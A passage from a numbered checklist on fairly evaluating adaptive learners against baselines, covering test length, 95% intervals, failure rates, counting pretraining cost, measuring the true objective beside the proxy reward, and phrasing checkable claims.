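7. Continue until the known weaknesses of the baselines have had time to appear. If all the methods still look alike, lengthen the test or make it harder before concluding that they are equally good.
8. Report the difference from each baseline with a 95% interval, and the share of runs in which each learner failed. Use enough runs to detect the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
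9. Add up all the experience each learner used, including pretraining and tuning, and calculate how many changes it takes to recover that cost.
10. Measure the target objective for at least a sample of cases, and report it alongside the proxy reward.
11. State the result by naming the baselines. "Recovers faster than a fine-tuned policy with the same pretraining" is a claim that others can check, while "adapts faster" is not.
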